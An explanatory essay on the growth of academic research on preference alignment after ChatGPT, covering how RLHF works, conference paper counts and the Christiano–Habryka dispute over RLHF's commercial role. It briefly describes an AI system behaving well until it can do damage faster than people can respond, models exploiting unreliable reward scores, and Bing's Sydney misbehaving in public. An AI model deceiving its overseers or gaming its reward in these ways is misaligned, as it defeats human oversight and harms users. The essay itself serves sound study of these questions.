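# The growth of academic research on preference alignment after ChatGPT

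## Preference alignment and the questions about its growth

Preference alignment trains a language model on judgments about which of its answers people prefer, made by people or by another model standing in for them. OpenAI used it to make its chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and university researchers have since published a large number of papers on this and related methods. Many of those papers use the word "alignment", which broadly means making an AI system act as people intend or value. Researchers who worried about systems far more capable than any chatbot had used the word earlier.

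### How a text predictor becomes a chatbot

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed a language model a very large collection of writing, mostly from the web, and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside the model, whose count is the usual measure of its size) until it is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is bad at answering questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and stops. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said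 in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the pretrained GPT-3, if asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might bring up theories of gravity and the Big Bang, because it is predicting what a random web page would contain.

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. It usually begins with instruction tuning, which trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. The model still learns by predicting the next word, but all of the text now consists of requests and replies. Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google rewrote 62 existing language-processing datasets as instructions and trained a 137-billion-parameter model on them (*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, 2021). When neither model was given worked examples, it beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets from kinds of task left out of its instruction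 tuning. The same training made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks.

Instruction tuning shows a model one acceptable answer to each request, but not which of two acceptable answers is better or what to avoid. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies that information. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines RLHF as replacing a hand-written reward function with a learned model of preferences.

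The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper on the InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers for instruction tuning, which used about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked four to nine of the model's own answers for each prompt in another dataset of 33,000. Ranking four answers produces six preference pairs, and ranking nine produces 36.

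To learn from such pairs, researchers need a link between scores and choices. They mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), then:

P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of three points gives 95 percent. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score does not change it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this with chess ratings, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

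The formula is a consequential assumption about people. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, warns that researchers do not know how irrational or biased a given judge is, and that this can distort what they infer. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, because human judges make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious. The formula also gives each answer only one score, so two people who want opposite things look like noise around an average.

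The reward model is what holds the scores. It is itself a language model, altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer the labeler chose, y₂ is the one the labeler rejected, and σ is the function that turns a gap in scores into a Bradley–Terry probability. If the reward model gave the chosen answer a probability of 73 percent, the loss is 0.31. If it had given 27 percent, the loss would be 1.31, and training would raise the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose judgments were not in their training data with about 70 percent accuracy. By that measure, a reward model predicted a labeler's choices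 nearly as well as another labeler would. Outsiders had little chance to check such figures for other reward models. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that developers credited reward models with much of their systems' performance but had published very little about them.

In the last stage the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training maximizes one expression:

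E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

- x is a prompt, and y is the answer that the model in training writes to it.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer.
- π(y|x) is the probability of the answer under the model in training, and π₀(y|x) is its probability under the instruction-tuned model from which training started.
- β is a positive number that the developers choose. It sets the price of drifting away from the starting model.
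- E is the average over prompts and answers.

If training has made an answer ten times as probable as it was at the start, the penalty is about 2.3β. Averaged over answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from answers much like the starting model's, and its scores are unreliable for very different text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, expected that without the penalty a model would drift into incoherent text with high scores. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues also mixed some ordinary pretraining into this stage, because the tuned models had done worse on standard tests such as reading comprehension.

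### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

RLHF in its modern form began with simulated robots and Atari games, not language. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of one-to-two-second video clips of a robot or a game and asked which was better. After about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot could do a backflip, a task for which there was no obvious way to write down the reward. The researchers cited a safety reason for the work, the concern that the objectives of reinforcement learning systems would not match human values.

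Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a small language model by later standards. With only 5,000 comparisons they made its prose more cheerful or more vivid, and people preferred the result to the untuned model's writing 86 percent of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers liked the copying, perhaps because some of them used it as a quick check on accuracy.

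For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues kept closer contact with their labelers and collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Judges preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Some of the feedback models' advantage came from writing longer summaries, but the researchers estimated that correcting for length lowered the models' scores by only about 5 percent. This paper too linked its method to longer-term worries about misaligned AI.

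InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to nearly any request a customer might type. Its best-known finding is that labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. The final training of the large version took less than 2 percent of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

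That finding concerns which responses OpenAI's contractors preferred on requests from OpenAI's customers. It does not mean that the small model knew more. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the small InstructGPT model did slightly worse than an untuned model of the same size. Contractors who had not supplied training data favored InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, and the results also held on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

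By January 2022 the InstructGPT models were the default on OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first application of the company's alignment research to its product. ChatGPT followed in November. According to OpenAI (2022), it was trained with the same methods, with added conversations in which human trainers played both the user and the assistant. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's tendency to ramble partly to trainers' preference for long answers that looked thorough. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* reported that the company released text-davinci-003 the same week as ChatGPT. That model was trained with RLHF, while its predecessor had learned only from demonstrations and highly scored samples. ChatGPT combined preference training with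 a newer base model, dialogue data and a free web page, so its success does not show how much the preference training contributed.

### Three questions and four explanations

The growth of academic work on preference alignment after ChatGPT raises three questions. Did commercial demand cause it? How did it change what researchers mean by alignment? Did it draw people toward or away from research on catastrophic risk (very large harms, such as loss of control over AI systems or help with mass-casualty weapons)? The InstructGPT paper already offered some support for both answers to the third question. Ouyang and colleagues conceded that work on current models does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems, but they also called RLHF a building block in several proposals for aligning such systems.

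The question about causes has at least four candidate answers, and they may all be partly right.

Commercial demand is companies' need for methods that make models usable and saleable. It reaches universities as funding, jobs, data and attention. InstructGPT fits this account well. OpenAI drew most of the prompts from its customers, and Ouyang and colleagues argued that, for those customers' tasks, spending on alignment was more cost-effective than spending on larger models. They also found that the standard academic datasets poorly matched customers' use. Classification and question answering made up only about 18 percent of that use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. A researcher who read this in 2022 could see which unsolved problems were valuable.

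Another possible explanation is that the work became cheap enough for academics to do. Lambert recalls how quickly small groups tuned Meta's LLaMA into Alpaca, Vicuna and other imitations of ChatGPT, using little human data and much text from other models. Direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model, came soon after. On this account, academics needed a model they could download rather than a company's encouragement.

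Another possible explanation for the growth is that safety researchers' ideas spread. The 2017 and 2020 papers explicitly state a safety motive, and InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's alignment team. But people could adopt the method without sharing that motive. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short note written soon after the paper came out, recommends it even to readers who care purely about capabilities, "beyond the obvious alignment angle".

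Finally, research on preference alignment may have grown because language model research as a whole grew. Google's work on instruction tuning came out of ordinary language-processing research and aimed to improve performance on unfamiliar tasks. Xiao and Zhu's (2026) university textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models*, places a chapter on alignment between those on prompting and inference and devotes it to instruction tuning and human feedback. Students who use such a book learn about alignment as another stage of building a model.

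Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | Timing | Topics | Funding | When industry changes course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial demand | Growth starts once ChatGPT has shown that the method sells; groups with company ties move first | What improves a product: following instructions, tone, refusals, cheaper labeling | Company money, jobs and computing arrive before the papers or with them | Academics follow within months |
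| Cheap open models and methods | Jumps follow releases of model parameters, datasets and simpler algorithms | Whatever a small group can run: small models, new loss functions, reused data | Ordinary grants are enough | Academics stay until open tools for the new method exist |
| Spread of safety researchers' ideas | Growth starts before ChatGPT and follows citations and people out of safety teams | Faulty reward models, deception, supervision of systems that outperform their supervisors | Charities and public safety programs pay a large part | Academics stay with the original problem |
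| General growth of language-model research | Preference papers keep a steady share of all language-model papers | The same mix as in the rest of the field | The same sources as in the rest of the field | Academics move with the whole field, no faster than their neighbors |

Timing alone cannot show which of these explanations is right, because commercial demand and cheap open models would both place the rise in 2023, and a count of papers by year cannot separate causes that arrived a few months apart. The causes are also not independent, since a company may publish a model's parameters for business reasons and university researchers can then download them for free. To isolate ChatGPT's effect, we would need to estimate how much smaller this literature would be if ChatGPT had failed as a product but the same ideas and open models had been in circulation.

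RLHF had been public for more than five years when ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that the spread of ideas doesn't fully explain the growth. But academics who liked the method in 2021 had few suitable models to try it on. GPT-3's parameters were not public, and instruction tuning had hurt the smaller models that Wei and colleagues tried. Human data was also expensive, with budgets that Lambert puts at $100,000 to $1 million, more than open groups could afford.

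The best test is probably what researchers do when companies change course, as they now have. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert identifies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the main innovation in post-training. In this method, the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct, rather than from preferences. Academics who kept working on preferences after that change had some reason other than following industry. It is harder to tell why others left, because the new method was openly available almost from the start. Its name comes from Tülu 3, an open project of late 2024 on which Lambert worked.

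## How many papers there were

The two largest recent counts of alignment research cover all of AI safety, with preference training as one category. Both took all the papers accepted at a group of conferences and used a language model to sort them by subject, based on their titles and abstracts. Machine-learning researchers publish most of their peer-reviewed work at conferences.

One of these counts, from a 2026 project, covers papers from 2019 onward at the three leading general machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). The model DeepSeek V4 Flash assigned each of 55,794 papers to one of four classes: safety of advanced AI, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers (4.2 percent) in the safety class and then sorted those into 17 topics.

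Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences: the same three, the AI conference AAAI, three on language processing and three on ethics and society. They wanted to know whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities, and found no safety paper whose abstract named those communities. A cheap model first screened all the papers, keeping doubtful cases, and produced 3,172 candidates for the safety class. A second model, with much longer instructions, then classified safety as each paper's primary goal, one of several equal goals or a side note. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers where it was a side note, which left 2,182 safety papers.

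| Year | Accepted at three conferences | Safety papers | Share | Accepted at ten conferences | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 8,302 | – | – |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 8,633 | – | – |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
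| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | – | – | – |

Silva and Oduro's total leaves 126 safety papers for 2021 and 2022 together. The 2026 row covers only ICLR and ICML, because NeurIPS had not yet taken place. Leaving out NeurIPS probably has little effect on the percentage, since safety's share is similar at the three conferences.

### How much of the growth came from bigger conferences

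A larger conference accepts more papers on nearly everything, so the change looks bigger in the raw numbers than it was. ICLR submissions rose by 47 percent in 2024 and 61 percent in 2025, according to *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* (Zou, 2024). For 2026, ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 submissions and 5,355 accepted papers.

The effect is easy to separate for the steepest part of the rise. Between 2023 and 2024, safety papers at the three conferences went from 101 to 370. That growth is the product of two factors:

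growth in safety papers = growth in accepted papers × growth in safety's share

3.66 = 1.35 × 2.72

If safety papers had kept their 2023 share of 1.5 percent, the three conferences would have accepted about 136 of them in 2024. Conference growth therefore accounts for about 35 of the 269 additional papers. The ten-conference figures give almost the same result. The number of safety papers grew 3.63-fold, with the total number of accepted papers growing 1.35-fold and safety's share growing 2.68-fold.

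Conference growth mattered more in the following year. Safety papers doubled, from 370 to 744, while the conferences grew by 38 percent. If safety papers had kept the same share of all conference papers, that growth would have added 139 of the 374 additional papers.

Ethics papers made up between 5 and 7 percent of Silva and Oduro's collection throughout, so the rise in safety's share doesn't reflect greater acceptance of work on AI's harms in general. Safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213.

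The close match between the two counts is weaker confirmation than it seems. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supply 59 percent of Silva and Oduro's papers, both projects used DeepSeek models, and their four classes have almost the same names. The counts could match this closely even if the projects' shared definition of safety were a poor fit for preference research.

### Comparison with all language-model papers

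Yearly figures for safety papers allow a rough test of whether preference research merely kept pace with language-model research.

The baseline comes from *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, by Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025). They collected 168,331 papers from 77 computer-science conferences and used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to identify those about large language models from their titles and abstracts. They count BERT, a 2018 Google model that cannot hold a conversation, as a large language model, so their series begins well before chatbots.

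| Year | Language-model papers at 77 conferences | Safety papers at three conferences | Safety papers per 100 language-model papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 503 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 2020 | 1,105 | 26 | 2.4 |
| 2021 | 1,595 | 31 | 1.9 |
| 2022 | 2,027 | 48 | 2.4 |
| 2023 | 3,854 | 101 | 2.6 |
| 2024 | 7,109 | 370 | 5.2 |

The last column isn't a true percentage, because the two counts cover different conferences and some safety papers have nothing to do with language models, but its changes over time are still informative. For five years the ratio stayed close to two. In 2023 language-model papers grew 1.9-fold and safety papers 2.1-fold, so the field's general growth nearly accounts for that year's increase in safety papers. In 2024 language-model papers grew 1.8-fold, but safety papers grew 3.7-fold.

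Language-model researchers moving to the three machine-learning conferences could explain some of the 2024 jump, but this is unlikely to be the main explanation. In Silva and Oduro's count, which also includes the main language-processing conferences, the ratio of preference-alignment papers to all language-model papers nearly doubled too, from 4.2 to 8.2 per hundred. Some movement is plausible because the machine-learning conferences had more room for language-model papers. Xia and colleagues found that these papers made up about 20 percent of the programs there in 2024, compared with more than 60 percent at the main language-processing conferences.

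The only evidence for the period after 2024 is rough and comes from the keywords that authors attach to their papers. Four spellings of "large language model" have a total of 1,366 entries in Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2025 Venue Overview* and 2,620 in its *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, an increase of 92 percent. A paper that lists two spellings is counted twice, and it is unclear whether the keywords come from all submissions or only from accepted papers. Relative to the size of the conference, the increase was 13 percent if they come from all submissions and 33 percent if they come only from accepted papers. Safety's share of accepted papers rose by 37 percent between 2025 and 2026, so safety was probably still gaining on language-model research as a whole, but by much less than in 2024.

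General growth therefore explains the number of safety papers fairly well up to 2023 but poorly in 2024. The same may be true of preference research, depending on how many preference papers the classifiers counted as safety papers.

### Preference papers inside and outside the safety class

In both studies, the topic closest to preference alignment is "alignment training". It accounts for 457 of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences (19.6 percent) and 398 of the 2,182 at the ten (18.2 percent). In both it ranks behind interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In Silva and Oduro's count it also ranks slightly behind red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its failures. Alignment training makes up 0.8 percent of all accepted papers in one study and 0.6 percent in the other.

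Those percentages are small for a method behind most chatbots, partly because they include the years before 2023, when many papers were accepted but few were about alignment training. Silva and Oduro report that red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards grew as companies deployed chat models. The broader groups that include these topics grew from 18 percent of safety papers in 2020 (about six papers) to 60 percent in 2025 (about 770).

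The other reason is that a paper can use preference training without being a safety paper. Silva and Oduro's classifier counts a paper as safety research only if safety is at least an equal goal, and puts work on performance, efficiency or generalization in a general class. For example, a paper might propose a new variant of direct preference optimization (DPO) and show that judges prefer the resulting chatbot's answers. If it never mentions harm, it belongs in the general class under those rules, however often it uses the word "alignment".

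One example is AVERE, from Paper Notes' *Alignment & RLHF*, a collection of summaries of ICLR 2026 papers. It uses preference optimization to make models better at recognizing emotions in audio and video, so it belongs to the literature on preference methods but has no evident safety purpose. Another paper in the collection extends preference training from pairs of answers to ranked lists and reports better results than DPO. Its title refers to empowering "LLM alignment", but its contribution is a statistical model of choice, so a careful reader could put it in either class.

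Neither study reports how many preference papers it put in other classes. Leaving them out could have a large effect on the count, because the other classes are much bigger. From 2023 to 2026 the three conferences accepted 37,538 papers that the classifier did not label as safety. If only 1.2 percent of them were about preference training, there would be as many preference papers outside the safety class as alignment-training papers inside it. If a fifth of the 37,538 papers concerned language models, which is roughly the share that Xia and colleagues found at such conferences in 2024, about one in 16 of those language-model papers would have to be about preference training to reach that number.

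Silva and Oduro's classification of safety papers often differs from an older one. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 conference papers for safety and ethics keywords and had a language model check the matches. Silva and Oduro's collection included 1,882 of the papers Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety. Silva and Oduro's screening model had put only 27 percent of these in the safety class, with 31 percent under reliability, 32 percent under general machine learning and 10 percent under ethics.

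Some of the roughly 604 papers in the general group may concern preference training. But Silva and Oduro describe the group as papers that use safety vocabulary in another sense, such as work on "conservative" reinforcement learning, so preference papers may be a small minority. The comparison also excludes any preference paper that matched none of Roytburg and Miller's keywords.

In Paper Copilot's keyword list for ICLR 2025, neither "RLHF" nor "alignment" is among the eight most common keywords. The eighth has 161 entries, so each of those exact terms has at most 161. For ICLR 2026 the limit is 329. But authors also use keywords such as "human feedback", "preference optimization" and "preference learning", and these loose limits apply to each keyword separately.

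Silva and Oduro may also have counted papers that use no preference data, because they place alignment training in a group called "Capability Control & Unlearning", where unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge. Even 457 is therefore not a strict minimum. The published figures are consistent with a total near the official one or one several times as large. The three-conference project has released its classifier's label and reasoning for every paper, so searching its general class for terms such as "RLHF", "DPO" and "preference optimization" would narrow the range considerably.

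### How definitions shape the totals

The two studies differ on what safety researchers worked on before ChatGPT. In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail) was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva and Oduro's count, interpretability and related work made up 56 percent of safety papers in 2020.

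Most of this difference probably comes from how Silva and Oduro classify research on image recognition. They treat robustness as a safety topic when it concerns language models or agents, but as a reliability topic when it concerns narrow vision models, and much of the robustness research before 2023 dealt with image classifiers. Over all years, they have 127 papers on adversarial robustness from ten conferences, while the other project has 298 from three. Silva and Oduro also count interpretability research as safety whenever it gives general insight into how models work, even if it studies a toy model.

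The disagreement looks worse because the numbers are small. Silva and Oduro's 2020 data include only 34 safety papers, so 56 percent means 19 papers. They warn that shares based on fewer than 50 papers are unstable. Neither version is a good basis for claiming that ChatGPT shifted research from one topic to another.

Broader definitions would change the totals far more. *How we define AI safety*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counts any research meant to ensure that AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects. A chatbot's intended job is to follow instructions, so most research on preference training would qualify. Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition because it matches the one in AI companies' safety frameworks. They also classify work on social bias in language models as ethics unless its authors treat bias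 mainly as a safety problem. A paper that uses preference data to reduce stereotyping could therefore be classified as ethics, and one that uses the same data to reduce dangerous answers as safety.

### Errors in the labels

Silva and Oduro tested their labels by giving samples of papers to a second model, Gemma 4, from a different company. On whether to keep a paper (as either safety or ethics) or drop it, the two models agreed 98 percent of the time. On whether the concern was more than a side note, they agreed 85 percent of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds. Most papers pass that test, so two models that passed papers at random at the same rates would often agree too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

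κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here κ is 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 72 percent agreement. Kappa can understate agreement when one label dominates, and Silva and Oduro also report a value of 0.79 on a measure less sensitive to that problem. One of the researchers reviewed the 34 papers on which the models disagreed at this step and agreed with the original model on 29. The models agreed on a paper's broad topic group, which matters for the share of alignment training, 85 percent of the time, with a κ of 0.83.

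These checks make the trend more trustworthy than the total. If a classifier wrongly rejects a third of safety papers every year, the total is too low but the growth rate is right. Silva and Oduro's looser first-stage count follows the same curve as their final one, about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher. The checks are less informative about preference papers, because they test whether the labels follow the written definition, and under that definition the classifier is right to exclude a preference paper with no safety aim.

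A change in vocabulary is harder to rule out. Both projects worked from titles and abstracts, where researchers say what they think will interest reviewers. If researchers began calling a method "alignment" instead of "learning from preferences" and mentioning harmlessness, a classifier could count more safety papers even if the experiments stayed the same.

Conference counts also leave out most preprints, workshop papers, blog posts and company reports. Roytburg and Miller include "Findings" papers, which language-processing conferences publish outside the main program, but Silva and Oduro exclude them.

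Counting by citations includes more preprints but has its own problems. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started from about 350 papers, gathered about 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used Anthropic's model Claude to keep those that were clearly about safety. The database has since grown to nearly 4,000 papers. Its creator, a newcomer to the field, warns that it is biased toward the starting papers and probably misses work from 2020 and 2021, which would exaggerate the growth. The creator also suspects, but has not measured, that most of the papers are not substantive.

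An earlier collection of alignment writing, by contrast, undercounted papers published after 2020 because most of the reading lists it drew on had not been updated since. The researchers who built it were surprised by the apparent fall in publications.

### Publication dates and ChatGPT

The year of a conference is a poor guide to when the work began. Authors submit to ICLR in the autumn before the conference, to ICML in the winter and to NeurIPS in May. ICLR 2023 papers were due in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, and ICML 2023 papers were due about two months after it. Of the 2023 conferences, only NeurIPS gave researchers much time to react. 2024 was the first conference year for which submissions to all three came after ChatGPT's release.

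Because of this delay, many of the papers published in 2023 were already finished or well under way when ChatGPT was released. So although safety research grew only slightly faster than language-model research that year, this doesn't show that ChatGPT had little effect on it. The jump came when we would expect it to if ChatGPT had changed what researchers chose to work on.

The timing of the jump is also consistent with cheap tools being the cause. Meta had released LLaMA by February 2023 and the DPO paper appeared that May, both before the first deadline for a 2024 conference.

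The yearly totals give less support to the view that the spread of safety researchers' ideas was enough by itself to cause the growth. Before ChatGPT, safety papers at the three conferences rose from 9 in 2019 to 48 in 2022, and their share of accepted papers nearly tripled. But language-model papers quadrupled over the same three years, so most of this growth could have happened without any new interest in safety.

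## What the people involved say

A few researchers have explained why they chose to work on preferences. The most detailed account comes from Paul Christiano, who was first author on the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, he defended his earlier work in an online post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Other people worried about AI risk had accused RLHF researchers of doing harm by making AI more useful and profitable.

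### Christiano's reasons

Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people evaluate its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to act in ways they rated highly. He expected serious problems with this, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an action, and because a system might behave well until it had a chance to do damage faster than anyone could respond.

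Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to weren't interested in the deeper problems of training on human judgments. They thought such training was too expensive to be practical. Christiano wanted to show that the basic method worked so that people would start fixing those problems. He also argued that more ambitious proposals needed the same parts, especially a reward learned from an expensive overseer, and that safety researchers needed practice in turning theories into working systems. He thought the alternative was a field that deliberately avoided any problem whose solution might make AI useful.

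Christiano did not think all research on RLHF was justified. He asked readers to "reject a vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, and wanted each project to come with an argument that it addressed an important failure. His examples included getting correct answers in areas where human overseers can't easily judge them, and studying cases where a model seems to have information that its answers to users leave out. A paper that shows only that a new loss function wins more comparisons would not meet this standard.

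Christiano had an obvious interest in concluding that his own work had done good, but the 2017 paper had already stated the safety motive. He had expected techniques that go beyond RLHF, such as having AI systems debate each other, to start working on much smaller models than they did, and he conceded that he was wrong by a factor of about 100. In a footnote added later, he guessed "wildly" that he had been among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, though not the top ten, and that he had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

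### The $10 billion argument

The sharpest exchange in the comments was about RLHF's commercial importance. Christiano had written that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the discussion site LessWrong, replied that he was "very confused" to read this so soon after ChatGPT's success.

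Habryka argued that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so it deserved most of the credit. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, which he guessed was equivalent to about $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities. That figure covered ChatGPT's whole impact, and he later attributed at least half of that impact to RLHF. He had been telling people for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercialization.

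Christiano thought other differences mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users, made it easy to try, and built it on a stronger model than the original GPT-3. The public had also not noticed how much language models had improved. He believed the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had used supervised training on good dialogues and no reinforcement learning.

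The closest thing to a test was comparing text-davinci-002 with its successor, text-davinci-003, the RLHF model that OpenAI released the same week as ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. One commenter, who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year, noticed a much bigger change between the untuned model and 002 than between 002 and 003. Another had tried to hold conversations with 002 and found ChatGPT clearly better from the day it came out. These were impressions, and OpenAI may have trained the two models on different data.

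Even a careful comparison of the two would not have tested a chatbot made without human preferences, because human ratings had also helped shape 002. Someone also has to decide which dialogues are "good dialogues". Christiano's claim is therefore mostly about whether the reinforcement learning stage was necessary.

Habryka replied that average quality was the wrong measure because companies need a chatbot that won't embarrass them. He thought it would be much harder to write examples that teach a model what to avoid. A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, began behaving badly in public. Habryka called it "economically unviable" and took it as evidence for his view, relying on a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had not used RLHF. Another commenter blamed poor training, noting that Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Habryka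 conceded that this was plausible but remained skeptical.

OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries partly supports Habryka, since preference training clearly beat imitation, but that work can't show how many people would have signed up for a chatbot trained another way.

The $10 billion figure was less contentious than it first appeared, though nobody in the exchange had measured any of the quantities involved. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside large technology companies. He guessed that this total varied by about half from year to year, and that half of the variation depended on how well products did. By that estimate, $50 billion to $125 billion depended on products, and ChatGPT would need to account for 8 to 20 percent of it to reach $10 billion. Christiano, who had been using a narrower definition of investment, said he could probably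 accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent. A third commenter thought the totals were inflated and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies.

Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about the consequences. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the additional money would go more directly toward building such systems and that ChatGPT might have made the race between companies much worse.

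### Would someone else have built it?

The deeper disagreement was about what would have happened without the safety researchers. Christiano was sure that someone would have used RLHF sooner or later. He said ChatGPT was built by the team of John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano thought Schulman would have done this or something equally good anyway. The description of a podcast interview, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024), also credits Schulman with leading ChatGPT's creation.

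Habryka guessed in reply that Schulman was motivated by safety too, and might have refused to work on RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it was removing an obstacle to commercialization. Christiano doubted this because his own guess was that Schulman wanted to make useful things.

Habryka suggested that better evidence would be an RLHF team at a company with no close ties to Christiano's circle. The only one he knew of at an organization focused on capabilities was at Anthropic, which he didn't count because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind would not be clearly independent either, because its researchers had worked on the 2017 paper and Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on tuning language models with human feedback, later moved there. Companies that took up RLHF after November 2022 can't settle the question, because they had all seen ChatGPT succeed.

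The lack of independent teams before ChatGPT is weaker evidence than it looks. Christiano acknowledged that most of the work building on RLHF hadn't worked well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He considered this the best argument that his research had made little difference, since people could have waited for those models. It would also explain why a company interested only in products didn't pursue RLHF earlier.

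Habryka accused RLHF's defenders of changing their story. He recalled them arguing that nobody else was likely to do the work, and that if RLHF were so valuable commercially, more people focused on capabilities would already be doing it. He said he might be misremembering. Christiano answered that he had always expected RLHF to arrive eventually, and that the benefit of his work was getting it earlier and in a cleaner form. They still disagreed about how much later RLHF would have arrived without that work, and neither gave an estimate.

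Christiano has the better case on the narrower point, because a method that had been public for five years was unlikely to stay unused once models were good enough to sell. But this also makes commercial demand a more important part of the history. If companies would have built RLHF without any safety researchers, those researchers had more effect on its timing than on whether it was built.

The dispute also bears on why university researchers went on to study preference methods. If supervised training on dialogues would have produced an equally popular chatbot, ChatGPT's success could just as easily have led academics to study instruction tuning, and the popularity of preference methods is partly due to OpenAI's choice. If only RLHF could make a chatbot safe enough to sell, demand for chatbots was bound to create demand for research on preferences.

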